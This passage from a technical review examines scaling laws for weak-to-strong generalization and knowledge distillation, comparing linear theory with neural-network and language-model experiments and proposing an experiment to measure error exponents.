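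The exponent in n can improve only if the bias R shrinks faster than n^(−g) and there are enough surrogate samples. When the source is a model trained on noisy labels, the minimax bound implies that the exponent can improve across the whole class of targets with r up to 1 only if that model was trained on many more than n true labels.

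## Measurements on neural networks

The linear theory predicts how fast the errors of a teacher, its student and a student trained on true labels fall as the dataset grows. Most experiments on trained networks instead measure how much a student outperforms its teacher at a single dataset size, which gives little information about exponents.

### The gap-recovery measure

According to Ildiz and colleagues, GPT-4 trained on labels from GPT-2 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 in one of the original experiments by Burns and colleagues. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, note that students also beat their teachers when training changed only a linear layer on frozen features, which is close to the setting of the linear theory. Fine-tuning the whole network worked better, but training had to stop early to keep the students from overfitting to their teachers'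 labels.

Burns and colleagues use a measure called the performance gap recovered, which depends on both the constants and the exponents of the scaling laws. If the teacher, the student and an identical student trained on true labels all have the same exponent, the measure approaches a value set by their three constants. If the teacher's exponent is lower than the other two, the measure approaches 1 regardless of the constants.

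The fraction of the gap between teacher and twin that the student recovers tends to 1 even if the student's error scales worse than the twin's. Suppose that with n samples the teacher's error stays at 0.1, the student's is n^(−1/4) and the twin's is n^(−1/3). At a million samples, the student has recovered 76 per cent of the gap, and its error is 3.2 times the twin's. At 10^12 samples, it has recovered 99 per cent, but its error is 10 times the twin's.

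The measure does have one practical advantage over fitting an exponent, which requires a good estimate of the error that no model can avoid. That error cancels out of both differences in the measure.

### Three teachers at one dataset size

Ildiz and colleagues supplement their theory of the optimal teacher with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their teachers were three-layer convolutional networks with 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters. The student was a much larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, which they fine-tuned on each teacher's predictions. It was more accurate than each of its teachers but less accurate than the same network fine-tuned on the true labels.

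They attribute the shortfall to the teachers' failure to drop weak features in the way their theory recommends. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and ordinary teacher mistakes could produce the same result. Unlike in the theory, the teachers labelled the images they had trained on, so the student received no new inputs.

Measurements at a single dataset size, here CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, cannot determine an exponent. A student with twice its twin's error at that size could have the same exponent and twice the constant, or the same constant and an exponent lower by 0.064. Adding teachers doesn't distinguish these cases, because each new teacher adds another unknown constant and exponent. At best, the three teachers could show how the student's error depends on teacher size, over only a 4.5-fold range of sizes.

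### A fitted law for language models

A much larger study does vary the amount of data. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text. Distillation here means training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of the token that actually follows. They measured error by the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the true next token.

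For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of real text, their fit is

L(N, D) = 1.22 + (3355/N^0.408 + 18186/D^0.431)^0.452.

The constant 1.22 is the estimated unavoidable loss. When data are the bottleneck, the rest falls as D^(−0.19).

For a student whose teacher has loss L_T, the fit is

L_T + F · (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764,

where N and D now describe the student. The factor F is

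F = L_T^(−2.55) · (1 + (L_T / (1.315·L(N, D)))^(1/0.09))^(−47).

It shrinks quickly as the student becomes a stronger learner relative to its teacher. The teacher's size and training data enter only through L_T. A better teacher lowers the first term but is harder to imitate, so beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse.

The next table applies these formulas to a student with 546 million parameters. A teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter has about 1.8 billion parameters if its loss is 2.25, and is the same size as the student if its loss is 2.52.

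| Student's tokens | Trained on real text | Teacher with loss 2.25 | Teacher with loss 2.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2.55 | 2.44 | 2.56 |
| 32 billion | 2.40 | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| 128 billion | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.52 |
| 512 billion | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.52 |

The fits are accurate to about 1 per cent, or 0.02 in these units. With the better teacher, 8 billion distillation tokens are equivalent to about 21 billion tokens of real text, but 512 billion are equivalent to only about 200 billion. Busbridge and colleagues also find that, in general, training on real text works better than distillation once the student has enough tokens or compute, and that this crossover comes later for larger students.

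The second formula describes how the student approaches its teacher's loss, not the unavoidable loss. Its exponent of 0.49 (0.637 × 0.764) is therefore not an improvement on the 0.19 for real text. With a fixed teacher, the student's excess loss eventually stops falling, so its exponent is zero. With the published coefficients, the data term also makes up less than 2 per cent of the bracket for any student in the study's size range with at least 4 billion tokens. Nearly all the benefit of more data comes through L(N, D), the law for real text.

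The 697 distillation runs do not show whether weaker teachers change the exponent, because the fit uses one set of coefficients for all teachers and so assumes the exponent is the same for each. Refitting the data exponent separately for each teacher would be an easy first test.

The formula also cannot describe weak-to-strong gains, because its second term is always positive and so the predicted student never beats its teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues varied the distillation data from 8 to 512 billion tokens, students larger than their teachers overtook them at intermediate amounts, then got worse again and approached the teacher's loss. Linear students behave the same way if their regularisation doesn't increase with the number of inputs. In both cases the loss falls and then rises, so no single exponent describes how it changes with the student's sample size.

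### Comparison with the linear ceiling

Busbridge and colleagues find that training directly on real text always gives a lower loss than distillation if the computing budget must also cover the teacher's training. Distillation saves resources when the teacher already exists or will serve several students. The ridge theory led to a similar conclusion. A well-tuned teacher's labels can be more useful than the same number of noisy true labels, but only because the teacher has already been trained on many true labels.

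The agreement is qualitative, because the linear ceiling limits what any method can learn from n true labels, while the language-model result compares two training methods at equal compute. The language-model result is also empirical, and the experiments don't rule out a better way of training the student. Wu, Chen and colleagues predict that a student can reach the minimax exponent while its teacher's error stays constant. Testing this would require teachers that get more data without getting better, but the teachers of Busbridge and colleagues all improved with scale.

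In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using both real text and the predictions of 24 different teachers. A teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, improved the student's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only 1.0 per cent. Judging by their models trained on more text, about a tenth more real tokens would have given the same improvement. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, worsened perplexity by 1.2 per cent but raised average accuracy on other benchmarks by 1.3 per cent, so whether a weak teacher helps can depend on the test. The main comparison keeps the student's size and data fixed, so it gives no scaling exponent.

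### Student error as a power of teacher error

In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) fit a formula that allows students to beat their teachers. They used Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained each teacher on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. The student then wrote its own solutions, and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token. Every student larger than its teacher became more accurate than that teacher. With the smallest teacher, which solved about 40 per cent of the test problems, the largest student reached 77.7 per cent, though much of that ability presumably came from its own pretraining.

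With sizes in billions of parameters, their fit for the share of problems the student still gets wrong is

0.97 · N_S^(−0.30) · N_T^0.27 · (teacher's error)^0.95,

where N_S is the student's size and N_T the teacher's, capped at N_S. The last exponent plays the same role as the power that Medvedev and colleagues derived for random features, where it was between about 1.5 and 2. Here it is close to 1, and a variant of the training method gave 1.01. If the relation also held as the teacher's dataset grew, with both sizes fixed, the student would have nearly the same exponent as its teacher and only a better constant.

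That condition is far from certain, because all the runs used the same 14,800 training problems. Size and error were also almost perfectly correlated among the original teachers, so the fit could not separate their effects. Bao and colleagues separated them by adding a few teachers that had learned from smaller models. They ran each combination of teacher and student only once, and they measured error as the total share of wrong answers, without adjusting for problems that no model could solve.

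The positive exponent on N_T means that, of two teachers with equal scores, the smaller one teaches better. This conflicts with the finding of Busbridge and colleagues that only the teacher's loss matters. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a teacher's error does not determine a linear student's error. In their example, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors. Busbridge and colleagues used teachers with the same architecture and training recipe, so teachers with equal losses may also have made similar errors.

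### Students that learn features

In the linear theory the features never change, so α and r are fixed before training starts. A network that learns features can change both, and weak labels may affect how many samples it needs to find a useful feature. Awano and Suzuki study a two-layer student whose pretraining has narrowed the relevant direction down to s dimensions out of d. Ignoring logarithms, the student needs about s^(3/2) teacher-labelled samples to find it. The bound for training the teacher is at least d^(p/2)·s^((p−2)/2), where p > 2 measures how hard the direction is to find from the target. With d = 10,000, s = 100 and p = 4, these formulas give 1,000 samples for the student and 10 billion for the teacher. Much of the difference arises because the student's inputs come almost entirely from the s-dimensional subspace. The teacher's errors limit how accurate the student can become.

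*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related model in which a student without pretraining learns essentially nothing from a number of samples proportional to d, even with true labels. A pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the teacher's bias. The error curve can therefore be flat, fall steeply and flatten again. The exponents from linear models describe learning once the features are fixed, so they do not determine when the steep part begins or whether weak labels delay it.

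### An experiment that would measure the exponents

A direct test needs matched error curves for three models, with n ranging over several powers of ten. At each n, one would train a teacher on n true labels, use it to label n fresh inputs, train a student on those labels, and train a second, identical student on the true labels for the same inputs. Because both stages use n inputs, the second student also shows the error a student can reach when trained directly on as many true labels as the teacher used. One would then divide the first student's error by each of the other two errors and plot the ratios against n on logarithmic axes. A flat line means the two errors differ only by a constant factor, and a steady slope means their exponents differ.

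Small differences in exponent are hard to see over a narrow range of n. A difference of 0.05 changes the ratio of two errors by 12 per cent over one decade of n and by 41 per cent over three. Each point would need several runs with different random seeds.

Measuring the exponent also requires knowing the unavoidable error. If the true excess error falls from 0.1 at a thousand samples to 0.01 at a million, the exponent is 0.33, but overestimating the unavoidable error by 0.005 would make it appear to be 0.43. Generating labels with a large frozen network and adding noise to them would avoid this problem, because the experimenter could compare every model with the noiseless target.

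The experimenter should re-tune the regularisation of all three models at each n, using the same small set of true labels, because a penalty or stopping time that suits a thousand samples can give the wrong slope at a million. A second true-label curve with the student's settings would show how much of any difference comes from tuning. The teachers should include one that overfits, one that is too small and one that is well tuned, because the ridge theory predicts that the student's curve will be steeper than the teacher's for the first, possibly for the second if the target is easy, and not for the third.

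If the students also see true labels, the experiment needs another control that replaces the teacher's predictions with equal probabilities for every class. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) did this in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* and often found larger improvements than with the real teacher. Those gains came from regularisation alone. Finally, running the experiment once with frozen pretrained features and once with full fine-tuning would show whether feature learning changes the slopes.
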